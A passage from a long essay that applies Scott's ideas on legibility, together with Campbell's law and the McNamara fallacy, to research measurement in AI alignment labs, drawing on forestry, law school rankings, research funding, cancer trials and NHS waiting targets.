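The tables covered wood that the state could sell and left out the grazing, fodder, thatch, berries and medicinal plants that villagers took from the same forest. At first these omissions affected only the records. But a standard tree was a poor guide to an old forest of mixed species and ages, so over the following decades the foresters replaced many such forests with blocks of Norway spruce or Scots pine, each block planted all at once. One calculation then worked for a whole block, and an inexperienced crew could follow the same instructions everywhere.

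The new forests made their owners richer for about a century, as the economist Brad DeLong recounts in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), a review of Scott's book. Their problems came from things the ledger didn't record. Clearing the underbrush drove out insects, birds and mammals, and without animals or rotting wood the soil lost nutrients. Trees of the same age fell together in storms, and pests that attacked one species could spread through the whole block. Scott quotes a German forester, Richard Plochmann, who estimated that two or three generations of pure spruce cut production by 20 to 30%.

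### How badly did the later crops do?

Popular versions of the story exaggerate how completely foresters remade the forests. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), the planners clear all the forests and plant identical spruces in a rectangular grid. James C. Scott says that foresters never fully achieved this, because storms, fires and the terrain got in the way and villagers kept grazing animals and taking firewood.

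The evidence of decline is also weaker than Scott's account suggests. A 1923 German report described poor growth in second and third crops of spruce in Saxony. In *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, Evans attributes much of the problem to foresters planting spruce on unsuitable sites. Later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem, according to *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency.

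| Plantation | Yield after replanting | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Radiata pine, South Australia | About 30% lower in the second crop, but replanted crops now do better than the first | Burning had destroyed organic matter and weeds had spread; foresters changed both practices and planted better stock |
| Chinese fir, southern China | About 10% lower in the second crop, up to a further 40% in the third | Growers removed or burned almost all organic matter, and soil eroded |
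| Patula pine, Swaziland (most of the forest) | Little change in the second crop, 11% higher in the third | Workers left branches and other debris on the ground; some of the third crop was probably genetically better |

Uniform planting doesn't always ruin the next crop. It didn't at the Swazi plantation, a single-species forest that its managers fell completely every 15 to 17 years. The Australian and Chinese cases support part of Scott's explanation, since growers there treated dead branches and leaves as waste, and yields fell once these were gone. But the Australian foresters needed more measurement to solve the problem. They found it by comparing measurements of two crops, and then fixed it.

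These comparisons probably exaggerate how common decline is, since foresters mostly made them where they were already worried. European forests now generally grow faster than they did 50 years earlier, but extra carbon dioxide and nitrogen from the air could be hiding a loss of fertility in the spruce plantations. FAO also attributes the faster growth to the end of raking up fallen leaves and needles, which villagers had done for generations to get bedding for their animals. At least one of the customary uses missing from the ledger had therefore been harming the forest.

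Scott's warning that uniform forests are fragile has held up better. *Results of the 2022 National Forest Inventory* (Riedel, 2024) reports that the area of spruce in Germany shrank by 460,000 hectares, or about a sixth, between 2012 and 2022, mainly because of drought, storms and bark beetles. Beech and oak also suffered from the drought, but their area grew. This only partly supports Scott, because about three-quarters of the remaining spruce forest is mixed with other species, and the losses may have more to do with growing spruce in a warming climate than with planting it in blocks.

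A forest can also change in ways that a timber ledger doesn't record, even if nobody replants it. Pretzsch (2018) examined wood from the oldest experimental plots in Central Europe and found that trees have grown in volume faster since 1870, while their wood has become less dense. A forester who counts only cubic metres will therefore overstate the increase in wood substance.

### Practical knowledge and the four conditions for disaster

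Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for the skill and judgement that people gain through practice in a particular place and can't easily write down as rules. In one of his examples, Squanto, a Native American, is said to have advised settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were as big as a squirrel's ear. This advice works in a late spring, when a fixed date would be too early. Scott also points out that workers can bring a factory close to a standstill by following its rules exactly, because the factory normally depends on them knowing when to depart from the rules. In alignment research, an experienced person might sense from a few odd answers that an experiment has gone wrong, even though every recorded score looks normal.

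Losing some of this knowledge is a cost, but usually not a catastrophe. Scott argues that the great planning disasters of the 20th century combined four conditions:

- **Administrative simplification.** Officials sort people, land or work into standard categories that they can record and compare.
- **High modernism.** Planners are confident that they can redesign a whole society on scientific principles.
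- **Coercive power.** An authoritarian state is able and willing to force the design on people.
- **A society unable to resist.** People lack the means to block or change the plan.

Tanzania had most of these conditions between 1973 and 1976, when the government moved five million farmers and their families into planned villages where it could provide services and collect taxes. According to DeLong's summary, many farmers ended up on poor soil or too far from their fields to keep pests off their crops, and crowding helped spread cholera and livestock diseases. The state was fairly weak, however, and farmers fled, smuggled and complied slowly, which limited the damage. This fits Scott's claim that the last two conditions matter.

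Legibility by itself only gives officials the ability to act. In occupied Amsterdam, city officials drew a map showing where Jews lived, which helped the Nazis deport them. Scott remarks that the same information could have been used to feed them. Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) therefore reads him as anti-authoritarian rather than anti-scientific. On this reading, he advises respecting local knowledge and letting the people a policy affects help design it.

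Casual uses of Scott often skip the other three conditions and treat legibility alone as enough to cause disaster. A lab that introduces a dashboard meets the first condition at most. Its researchers can argue with the managers, or resign and work elsewhere. Scott's theory gives reason to expect that such a lab will lose some practical knowledge, but not that it will face a disaster. Some AI safety writers also use "legible" in a looser sense, for problems whose importance outsiders can easily see.

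### Do firms do the same thing?

Scott thought his argument applied to large companies as much as to states. DeLong, who admires much of the book, considers this claim "at best undemonstrated". He sees metis everywhere in modern business, such as in the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode to scan and the experience pilots gain in simulators. He argues that firms that try to turn their workers into automatons usually fail and lose business to competitors that value skill. He adds, and Scott agrees, that nobody misses some lost skills, such as scrubbing clothes on a stone in the river.

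DeLong also complains that Scott repeats the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning without giving Hayek proper credit. Hayek had argued decades earlier that no central board could gather the knowledge scattered among people on the spot. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't make Scott's argument wrong.

The point about competitors is more damaging, because competition can correct firms' mistakes, and Soviet planners had no such check. But this depends on customers noticing when one firm's product is better than another's. Shoppers can taste a bland tomato and decide whether the low price makes up for it, whereas an AI company's customers can't tell whether its research on the behaviour of future models was shallow. A rival that did this research better might therefore gain nothing for years.

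Managers may also want numbers for reasons that have little to do with running the work. The historian Porter (1995) argues in *Trust in Numbers* that quantification becomes most important "where elites are weak" and outsiders distrust private deals. He compares the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences, with French state engineers. From 1936, Congress required the benefits of the Corps's flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's estimates, and it adopted increasingly uniform rules for calculating them. The French engineers knew the economics just as well, but they belonged to a secure and respected elite and kept more room for judgement.

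Two countries differ in many ways, so this comparison can't prove that distrust caused the American rules, but it does make them hard to attribute to greater expertise. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) likewise stresses that rigorous quantitative decision-making is not a sign that a field has matured. If Porter is right, a lab might build a dashboard because its board or the public doubts its researchers, before anyone knows how to measure their progress. That doubt may be reasonable. In an article, Porter describes the pursuit of objectivity as "very much a political value" and associates it with democracy as well as distrust.

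### Law schools and the *US News* rankings

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the annual *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, a case in which nobody had the power to coerce. For their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), they conducted more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students, and observed how schools and applicants used the rankings. In the years they studied, reputation surveys made up 40% of a school's score, selectivity 25%, graduates' success in finding work and passing the bar exam 20%, and the school's resources 15%.

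Schools changed their work to suit this formula. They offered more scholarships to applicants with high admission test scores, which left less money for students who needed help. They sent glossy brochures to people who filled in the reputation surveys. Careers staff tracked down graduates to record whether they had jobs, which left less time to help students find work. In *Rating the Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland explain that a school can rise only if another falls, so schools spend heavily on improving their numbers "regardless of the educational merit".

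Some of this was gaming. Schools moved applicants with low test scores into part-time programmes, which *US News* did not count until 2009, and gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates. The magazine and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules on reporting jobs, so that work in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as work in a law firm. Sauder did not think the new rules would end the problem, which he called "a continual game".

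Organisations can often satisfy an outside evaluator on paper without changing their everyday work. Sauder and Espeland, in *The discipline of rankings*, ask why law schools couldn't do this. They draw on Michel Foucault's argument that people under constant observation begin to police themselves. Applicants, employers, alumni and university presidents all saw the rank, and administrators began to check their own decisions against it throughout the year. Administrators also came to judge their schools by how far the schools fell short of a single standard, even if a school had been founded for another purpose, such as training lawyers for its own region.

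The people interviewed had some reason to blame a magazine for unpopular decisions, and there was no comparison group of unranked law schools. But general pressure on schools would not explain why many of the changes matched details of the formula, such as the gap for part-time students. In a 2006 article, Sauder and Espeland also argued that business schools suffered less because several publications ranked them, so a school that did badly on one list could point to another. The research doesn't show whether law graduates became worse lawyers. It is still better evidence for Scott's claim about markets than anything DeLong found in the book, since a private magazine got schools across the country to rearrange their admissions and budgets.

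### What outsiders gain

The rankings were popular because they helped applicants compare nearly 200 schools, which those with no lawyers in the family had little other way to do. The stricter rules on jobs also made it harder for a school to hide how many graduates had failed to find legal work.

In Cato Unbound's *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (2010), DeLong gives an older example of illegibility failing to protect people. In 542 the Roman emperor Justinian complained that landowners were hiring soldiers away from the army for their private business. The great landowner Flavius Apion used such men to intimidate his tenants. One tenant, Anoup, had borrowed 15 gold coins after his cattle died. He wrote to Apion begging for mercy and called himself a slave, although he was legally free. Justinian couldn't see what was happening on these estates, and Apion himself had headed the emperor's administration.

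Nobody knows whether Anoup would have fared better if Justinian had been able to see more. DeLong accepts that a state with good records can still terrorise people, but argues that hidden local arrangements often protect whoever is strongest locally. In a research lab, that person could be a senior scientist whose favourite projects always get computing power because nobody else can judge them.

A 1997 Swedish study shows how numbers can expose this kind of favouritism. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used a freedom of information request to obtain reviewers' scores for 114 applicants for medical research fellowships, then compared the scores with the applicants' publication records. Women needed to be about 2.5 times as productive as men to get the same score for competence, and applicants with ties to a committee member scored higher than their records explained. A later Swedish study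 found no such penalty for women but still found an advantage for applicants with ties to reviewers. Publication counts are a crude proxy for scientific ability, but comparing them with the scores revealed a bias that the reviewers' unexplained judgements had concealed.

Shared standards also help people who have no authority over each other. In the same exchange, Donald Boudreaux argued that widely legible information lets entrepreneurs cooperate over long distances and makes it easier to bring different ideas together. Alignment researchers benefit in this way when two labs run the same benchmark and can compare results.

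### Telling the three ideas apart

Suppose a lab's executives secretly keep an accurate count of the experiments each team completes. The researchers feel no pressure to corrupt the count because they don't know about it, and the executives haven't reorganised anything to make counting easier. If the executives cut a slow team's budget because they presume that whatever the count misses is unimportant, they have still committed the McNamara fallacy. Research could drift despite the secrecy, because the executives could shift money towards teams that run many quick experiments.

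In another lab, bonuses depend on an honesty benchmark, and teams train their models on near-copies of its questions. The executives know this, so they use a held-out test to estimate how much of each gain is real, discount the scores and continue to fund work that has no score. Campbell's law describes this lab well, and the gaming still takes up its teams' time, but its executives have avoided the McNamara fallacy.

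The German foresters could have replanted their forests while reporting honestly and knowing exactly what the villagers would lose. Their ledger probably became more accurate, because the growth tables fitted a block of young spruce better than an old mixed forest. An auditor who compared the ledger with the trees would have found nothing wrong. Campbell's first law, by contrast, predicts that an indicator becomes less reliable as people use it more.

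Campbell's second law, on damage to the work itself, is closer to Scott's argument. The Soviet nail factories also reported accurate figures while doing worse work. But the people under pressure there changed their work to meet a target, whereas in Scott's cases the people in charge redesign the work so that they can read and direct it, and may do so before setting any target. The law schools made some changes to meet a target and others to make their work easier to read and direct.

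| Idea | What it predicts in a research lab | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara fallacy | Directions without a score lose staff and computing power even when researchers rate them as important | Budgets follow researchers' ratings whether or not a direction has a score |
| Campbell's law | As more depends on a benchmark, its gains exceed those on a held-out test by a growing margin | The margin stays the same when the stakes rise |
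| Legibility | After managers require standard reports, projects become shorter and more alike | The reports become uniform but the projects stay as varied as before |

Timing can help to separate the effects of Campbell's law from those of legibility. A lab might start to require a written summary of every experiment its AI researchers run, and a year later make budgets depend on scores. If projects become more alike during the first year, the more likely cause is the managers' wish to read the work. If nothing changes until the second year, pressure from the scores is a better explanation. More uniform projects might also be an improvement, for example if they let a second team repeat an experiment. To find out what the lab had lost, someone would have to ask its researchers which projects they no longer propose, because those would not appear in the summaries.

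## What happens when research is counted

A university can count the papers its scientists published last year, but not the projects they rejected because the results would have come too late for the next review. Studies of how scientists respond to being measured therefore show more about how many papers they write, and where they publish them, than about which questions they stop asking. Only a change in the questions would be research drift. Scientists are still the closest human precedent for such drift, because they often choose their own topics and know how others will judge the results.

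### Paying universities for each paper

Australian universities began reporting their publications to the government in 1993, and in 1995 the government added publication counts to the formula that distributed part of their research money. An article in *Nature* earned a university no more than one in an obscure refereed journal. Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, calculated that each article was worth A$761 to a university in the 1996 funding round. By 2002 each was worth A$3,307, because the government was distributing much more money by formula.

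Butler sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index, a large database of scientific papers, into four groups by how often other papers cited their articles. The table shows how Australian universities' share of the world's papers changed in each group.

| Journals by citations per paper | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
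| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

Australian hospitals, government agencies and the national research organisation CSIRO had no such formula, and their output did not change direction at the same time. Newly created universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before. Butler acknowledged that the trend alone could not prove the formula was responsible, but these comparisons make some obvious alternative explanations less likely.

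All of this could have happened without any scientist changing topic. A chemist could split one project into two papers, write up old unpublished results, or send a rejected manuscript to an easier journal. Output rose in all nine broad fields that Butler examined, so there is no sign that scientists left some fields for others where publishing was quicker. But data on such broad fields would not show whether a chemist had given up a five-year problem for a one-year problem.

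### The dispute over Australian quality

In an earlier paper, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler reported that the country's share of papers in the index had risen by 25% in a decade while the citation impact of those papers had declined. Among 11 developed countries ranked by citation impact, Australia fell from sixth in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Butler blamed a growing "culture of evaluation" that rewarded the number of papers with little regard for their quality.

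The case became a standard warning about counting publications. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) later repeated the analysis with longer time series and tried to reconstruct Butler's data in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* They concluded that output and quality had improved, and that any effect of the funding on quality was positive.

Part of the disagreement is about dates. Australia had already fallen to tenth place by 1993, two years before publication counts entered the formula, so the formula can't have caused that fall. But Butler's explanation also included how universities had managed their own research since the late 1980s. A longer series includes the effects of later policies. For example, Australia introduced a national assessment of research quality in 2010, which could have improved citation results whatever the old formula had done. In a comment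 on the dispute, Diana Hicks stressed how hard it is to choose the year in which such a policy starts.

The two sides also emphasised different quantities. Suppose, with invented citation rates, that a country publishes 100 papers in top journals, with 10 citations each, and 100 in weak journals, with 2 each. If the numbers of papers grow by 28% and 100%, as the shares did in Butler's top and bottom groups, total citations rise by 40% while the average per paper falls by 15%. Van den Besselaar and colleagues' finding that total impact increased is therefore compatible with Butler's concern. But they also found that quality improved, which conflicts with it, so the difference between totals and averages can't fully explain the disagreement.

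Technical choices in counting papers can also determine whether a country's research appears to decline. In *The continuation of "the decline of UK science"*, Leydesdorff (2017) recalls a 1980s dispute about British research. One side divided the credit for international papers among the countries involved and used a journal list fixed in 1973. Leydesdorff argues that these choices made Britain appear to decline because it was collaborating more and publishing in new journals.

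The replies to the 2017 paper did not settle the dispute. Butler answered that the critics had misunderstood the Australian context. In *When social scientists disagree*, Martin (2017) asked how the two analyses could have reached opposite conclusions. According to Leydesdorff, Martin considered such disagreement inherent to the social sciences. Nobody disputes that Australia published more. The case is good evidence that universities respond to being paid for papers, but it does little to establish how this affects quality.

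### Did other funding systems change what people studied?

Norway designed its formula with the Australian warning in mind. As Schneider explains in *Publications or Citations*, Norwegian officials divided journals and book publishers into two levels. The higher level contains leading outlets that together produce about a fifth of a field's publications, and work published there earns more points. An article by several authors earns each institution only a fraction of a point, which discourages people from adding names.

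Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016) found in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* that Norwegian output rose, citation impact stayed stable and researchers did not move towards the weakest journals. They concluded that the Norwegian design had avoided the Australian outcome. A reply, *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, argues that their own evidence contradicts this conclusion. The comparison also depends on what happened in Australia, which is disputed.

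Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo (2019), in *Do performance-based research funding systems affect research production and impact?*, compared 31 countries from 1996 to 2016, so their results depend less on any one case. Eighteen of the countries had some form of performance-based funding. Publications rose by about 19% when a country introduced such a system, but the gain faded. The share of papers in the most-cited journals did not change, while average citations rose slightly. When the researchers allowed for worldwide changes from year to year instead of assuming a steady trend, the initial gain in publications fell to roughly 14% and could have been due to chance. All three worked for or with Italy's research evaluation agency. They date Australia's system from 2002, so their results do not test the 1990s formula.

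The UK provides a rare test of whether an assessment changed research topics. In its Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels grade departments, and the grades affect funding. Some economists feared that the 2014 round would push research from economics towards business studies. Vassallo and co-authors tested for this shift using synthetic control, which compares the group under study with a weighted combination of other groups chosen to match its past record. They found no evidence of the shift and no significant rise in output per author. This is evidence against drift, but it concerns only one shift between neighbouring subjects and would not show whether economists had chosen safer questions within economics.

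Other harms are plausible but less well established. *PRFS Design* (Arnold, 2017), a report for the European Commission, repeats an OECD list of the kinds of research that performance-based funding appears to discourage, including interdisciplinary, high-risk and unconventional work. Arnold also says that few evaluations of these systems exist, so the items on the list are better read as hypotheses.

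Scientists may also be slow to change topics because their skills and equipment are suited to their current work. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered grants for particular subjects. It took a lot of money to get them to change topics even slightly. A small payment per paper, which goes to the university rather than the scientist, would probably change where a scientist publishes well before it changed what the scientist studies.

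### Novel papers take longer to be cited

Citation counts are meant to fix the main fault of publication counts, since other scientists have to find a paper useful before they cite it. But citations take time to accumulate, and funders usually want to judge recent work. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan asked in *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017) whether this delay puts unusual papers at a disadvantage.

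They examined the research articles from 2001 in the Web of Science, a database covering all the main disciplines. A paper counted as novel if its reference list included two journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Its novelty score was higher if those two journals were rarely cited alongside the same other journals. About 11% of papers made at least one new combination, and the researchers called the top 1% in each field highly novel. They then tracked the papers' citations for up to 15 years.

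In their first few years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the 1% most cited in their field, but in the long run they were more likely to be. They also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, meaning fewer citations per recent article on average. Their influence varied more than that of other papers, and many had little.

The period over which citations are counted can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a conventional paper gets 10 citations a year for three years and 5 a year after that, while a novel one gets 3 a year for three years and then 12 a year. After three years the totals are 30 and 9, but after 15 years they are 90 and 153. A funder that looks only at the first three years would choose the conventional paper, even if the citation records were accurate.

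This study identifies a bias in the indicator but does not show that anyone changed their behaviour, since all the papers had already been written and nobody observed a scientist abandoning a novel project. New pairs of journals are also a crude proxy for novelty, because an original proof may cite only familiar mathematics journals. Finally, people who write unusual papers may differ from their colleagues in ability or reputation, which could explain some of their later success. This last objection matters less for a funder, because short-term citations would still undervalue those people's work.

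Replacing citation counts with expert judgement would not necessarily help. In an experiment at a medical research university, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned research proposals to expert reviewers, producing 2,130 evaluations. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Nobody knew how the projects would turn out, so the highly novel proposals may have deserved their lower scores. Still, a lab that relied on senior researchers instead of its dashboard could similarly favour familiar work.

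### Funding people for longer

If short review cycles discourage risky work, longer ones should encourage it. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested this in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) by comparing two ways of funding American life scientists.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, chooses scientists and lets them decide what to study. In the 1990s it funded them for five years at a time, treated the first review leniently, and phased out funding over two years if it did not renew an appointment. Most other academic life scientists depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which typically lasted three to five years, supported a specified project, and were harder to renew after a failure.

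The researchers compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but relied mainly on NIH grants. They weighted the comparison group so that its earlier record resembled that of the HHMI scientists. After their appointment, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the weighted group, 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations, and 35% more "flops", papers cited less than anything they had written before.

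Azoulay and colleagues take the extra flops as a sign of greater risk-taking. If HHMI had only picked rising stars, there should have been more hits but fewer failures. However, the HHMI scientists also wrote more papers, which weakens this argument. Their flops rose by 35% and their papers by 39%, which suggests that their failure rate per paper hardly changed, while their rate of top papers rose by about 40%. The keywords that librarians assign to biomedical papers are better evidence of exploration. The HHMI scientists' keywords were newer than the comparison group's and changed more after the appointment, which indicates that the scientists had moved to different topics.

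Selection could still explain part of the result. HHMI's committees may have spotted promising ideas that had not yet appeared in publications, and those ideas would have led to new keywords whoever funded them. HHMI also gave its scientists prestige, generous budgets and detailed feedback, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from longer funding or tolerance of early failure.

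Florian Ederer and Manso ran a laboratory experiment that isolated the timing of rewards. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, starting with instructions for a reasonably profitable approach. Selling at a different location could bring much higher profits, but finding the best combination of location, recipe and price took trial and error. Some earned half the profits from every round, some earned half the profits from only the last ten, and the rest received a fixed wage. By the final round, about 80% of those paid for late results had moved to the best location, compared with 60% of those on the fixed wage and 40% of those paid for every round.

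Because Ederer and Manso assigned the payment schemes at random, selection can't explain this difference. Running a lemonade stand is much easier than biomedical research, and everyone knew the experiment would end after 20 rounds. But the experiment shows that people paid for early results explore less, even when profit is measured accurately and nobody cheats. Paying for results from the last ten rounds also worked better than not paying for results at all, so the problem was which rounds counted toward pay.

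### Cancer trials that take 18 years

Drug research provides evidence on a larger scale, because the time companies need to prove that a treatment works varies greatly between cancers. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams used this variation in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015).

To show that a drug prolongs life, a trial usually has to run until enough patients have died to reveal a difference between the groups. One trial for metastatic prostate cancer took 3 years. Another, for prostate cancer that had not spread, took 18 because the patients lived much longer. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before they begin trials. A patent filed at the start of the first trial would have 17 years left when the trial ended, and one filed at the start of the second would have 2. Extensions can restore only part of the lost time.

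Budish and colleagues counted the trials that began between 1973 and 2011 for each type and stage of cancer. There were roughly 6,000 trials for localised cancers, which had a five-year survival rate of about 70%, and almost 12,000 for metastatic cancers, which had a rate of about 10%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the survival rate was associated with about 8.7% fewer trials. At the extremes, more than 17,000 trials were for cancers that had returned after treatment and fewer than 500 were for preventing cancer.

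Two comparisons make it less convincing that companies simply have more reason to study cancers that kill quickly, or that scientists have better ideas for treating them. Publicly funded trials declined less than private ones as survival time increased, although public funders faced the same diseases and had access to the same science. Budish and colleagues also found no comparable fall in investment as survival rose in leukaemia and other blood cancers. For these cancers, regulators had long accepted early endpoints, such as blood counts, which can be measured before survival can.

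The comparison is strong evidence of a change in what people study, because each trial is a decision to work on one disease and stage over another. It is not an experiment, though, since blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the distortion. That figure is much less certain than the pattern of investment, because they assumed that the missing research would have been about as productive as the research that took place.

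Companies had reason to neglect early-stage cancers because survival results arrived late. The McNamara fallacy does not explain the shortage of trials for these cancers, since survival is easy to measure, everyone considers it important, and everyone involved knew that early cancers mattered. Late results could lead to similar neglect in alignment research if a quick project has new results at every quarterly budget meeting and a slower one has nothing to report for a year. An AI lab does not face the companies' patent problem, but a manager under pressure to show progress before a product release or budget round has a similar reason to prefer the quick project.

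An early endpoint for the slower project could therefore attract people and computing power to it. For example, a lab might test whether a monitoring method developed on a small model still works on a somewhat larger one, without waiting for a much more capable system. But the early result may not predict the later one. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often preceded sudden death. When a large trial in the late 1980s measured survival, patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. An early endpoint attracts research whether or not it is valid, so researchers still need to run a few long trials to check it.

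### Searching where the data are

Data can also steer research even when no funder sets a target. Johannes Hoelzemann, Gustavo Manso, Abhishek Nagaraj and Matteo Tranchero studied this in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), using a mathematical model and a laboratory experiment. Participants searched among projects of unknown value. When the researchers revealed a project that was attractive but not the best, people explored less, and both individuals and groups could end up worse off than with no data.

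Accurate information can make people worse off. Suppose, with invented values, that ten scientists each choose one of three projects in each of two years. The projects are worth 0, 60 and 100, and everyone shares their results after the first year. With no data at the start, the scientists choose at random and get about 53 each on average in the first year. At least one of them almost certainly finds the best project, so in the second year they all choose it and get 100 each, for a two-year total of about 153 each.

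Now suppose a dataset reveals which project is worth 60. The others average 50 in the first year, so a scientist whose funder looks only at this year's result will stay with the known project. If all ten scientists do this in both years, they earn 120 each and never find the best project. A patient scientist could earn 150 by exploring first, but would earn 160 by staying with the known project while a colleague explored, so everyone has a reason to leave the exploring to somebody else.

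If the dataset had revealed the worst project, it would have helped, because people would have looked elsewhere. The model is therefore not an argument against collecting data in general. Data can do harm when it reveals a project good enough that people stop looking for a better one. An alignment method that steadily improves a benchmark but has little chance of working on more capable systems could be such a project.

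Research on human genes is similarly concentrated. In *Too Many Roads Not Taken* (2011), Aled Edwards and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of research on human proteins still concerned the 10% that scientists had known before they mapped the genome. Within one family of proteins, researchers concentrated on those for which chemists had made good tools. Later searches of the whole genome linked many neglected genes to disease, which suggests that scientists had not simply found the most important ones first. In 2018, Thomas Stoeger and colleagues found that properties that had made a gene easy to study with older methods, such as the abundance of its products, largely predicted how much attention it received.

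These studies show directly which topics scientists chose. They do not show that measurement moved anyone away from a better topic, since many of the neglected genes had never received much attention. It is also reasonable to study a protein for which good tools exist. The pattern becomes a problem if nobody makes tools for the other proteins, because scientists then avoid them, and that lack of interest gives toolmakers no reason to start.

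More data can also broaden research. Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan studied what happened when images from the US government's Landsat satellites became cheaper and easier to obtain. Scientists published more work using the images, and both the researchers and the places and topics they studied became more varied. Landsat covered almost the whole world, whereas the gene data covered a few favourite genes in depth. This suggests that, in a lab, rough measurements of many research directions may cause less drift than a precise score for one.

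### AI tools and the range of scientific topics

Scientists who use AI have a further reason to choose topics with plentiful data, because many AI methods need large datasets. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans looked for this effect in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and trained a language model to identify which ones had used AI. The model scored 0.875 against experts' labels, on a scale where 1 would mean it found every such paper with no false alarms.

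To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew equal-sized samples of papers with and without AI and measured how widely each sample spread. The AI papers spread 4.63% less widely. Papers that built on the same AI study also engaged with each other 22% less. They interpret this as many people working on the same popular problems without developing each other's ideas.

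Individual scientists had good reasons to use AI. Those who did published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. These figures don't measure how AI would affect a typical scientist's career, because early adopters may already be more ambitious, better funded or members of larger teams, and any of these could account for much of the gap.

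Selection affects the result on topics differently, because AI may suit some problems better than others. AI papers would then cluster on those problems even if no scientist had changed direction. The total range of science could also grow while AI papers remained narrow, if scientists wrote them in addition to the papers they would have written anyway. A paper's position in the mathematical space also depends on its wording, so AI papers might seem closer together partly because they describe similar methods. The difference is under 5%, which is small enough for these problems to matter.

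The study therefore shows that AI-assisted papers covered a narrower range of topics, but it is weaker evidence that AI caused scientists to leave other topics. A stronger test of causation would follow the same scientists before and after they adopted AI and compare them with similar colleagues who had not yet adopted it. Most of the AI in these papers was a tool that people applied to problems they had chosen, so the results do not show what happens when AI agents choose the experiments themselves.

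## Targets that worked and safeguards against distortion

Hospital waiting times in England are some of the best evidence that rewarding people for a number doesn't always do more harm than good. In the late 1990s some patients of the National Health Service (NHS) still waited more than 18 months for a planned operation. In 2000 the government announced that nobody should be waiting that long by March 2001, and that the limit would fall in steps to six months by the end of 2005. It published each hospital's results, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs.

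### Shorter waits than in Scotland

Scotland had run its own health service since 1999 and did not threaten its managers in this way. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) used this difference in policy to test the English approach in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* They compared how waits changed in each country between 1997 and 2004, so that any lasting difference between the two would cancel out. Relative to Scotland, the share of English patients on the list who had waited more than six months fell by about 20%, the share waiting more than nine months by about 35%, and the share waiting more than a year by about 60%.

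This result passed a check similar to the audit tests in schools. Officials judged hospitals by regular snapshots of the waiting list, and a hospital could improve its figures by suspending patients from the list. The researchers also used discharge records, which officials did not use to judge hospitals. These records showed the whole wait, including any suspension, and gave similar estimates. However, they omit patients who left the list without treatment, so the check is imperfect.

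Scotland's published figures were in some ways more misleading than England's, although less depended on them. They left out patients whom hospitals had coded as unavailable or of low clinical priority, about 28% of everyone waiting in December 2002. By early 2004, officially almost nobody had waited more than nine months, but the share was over 10% when the coded patients were included.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), a second paper by the same team, examines what English hospitals sacrificed to meet the targets. The researchers estimate that the policy cut the average wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile by 55 days, while patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, partly because they fell there, and the researchers found no effect on emergency admissions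 or length of stay. Deaths within 30 days of admission also fell relative to Scotland. But English hospitals under more pressure from the targets had similar death rates to the rest, so something other than the targets probably explains that fall.

Hospitals did manipulate their waiting lists. When the share of patients about to breach the target rose by one percentage point, a hospital suspended about 2% more patients and removed almost 3% more. It also admitted just under 1% more. Propper and colleagues think the manipulation was probably harmless, since they found no sign of worse care. But they acknowledge that some removed patients may never have had hospital treatment, and death rates among treated patients can't show what happened to those who weren't treated.

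### What inspectors found

Bevan and Hood (2006) are much less reassuring in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. They accept that reported waits improved dramatically, but argue that nobody knows how much of the improvement was real. NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulance services, supplied much of the data by which the government judged them, and nobody audited it systematically. Evidence of gaming emerged haphazardly, from inspections, surveys and inquiries.

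| Target | What some trusts did |
|---|---|
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | A third of ambulance trusts "corrected" longer response times to under 8 minutes |
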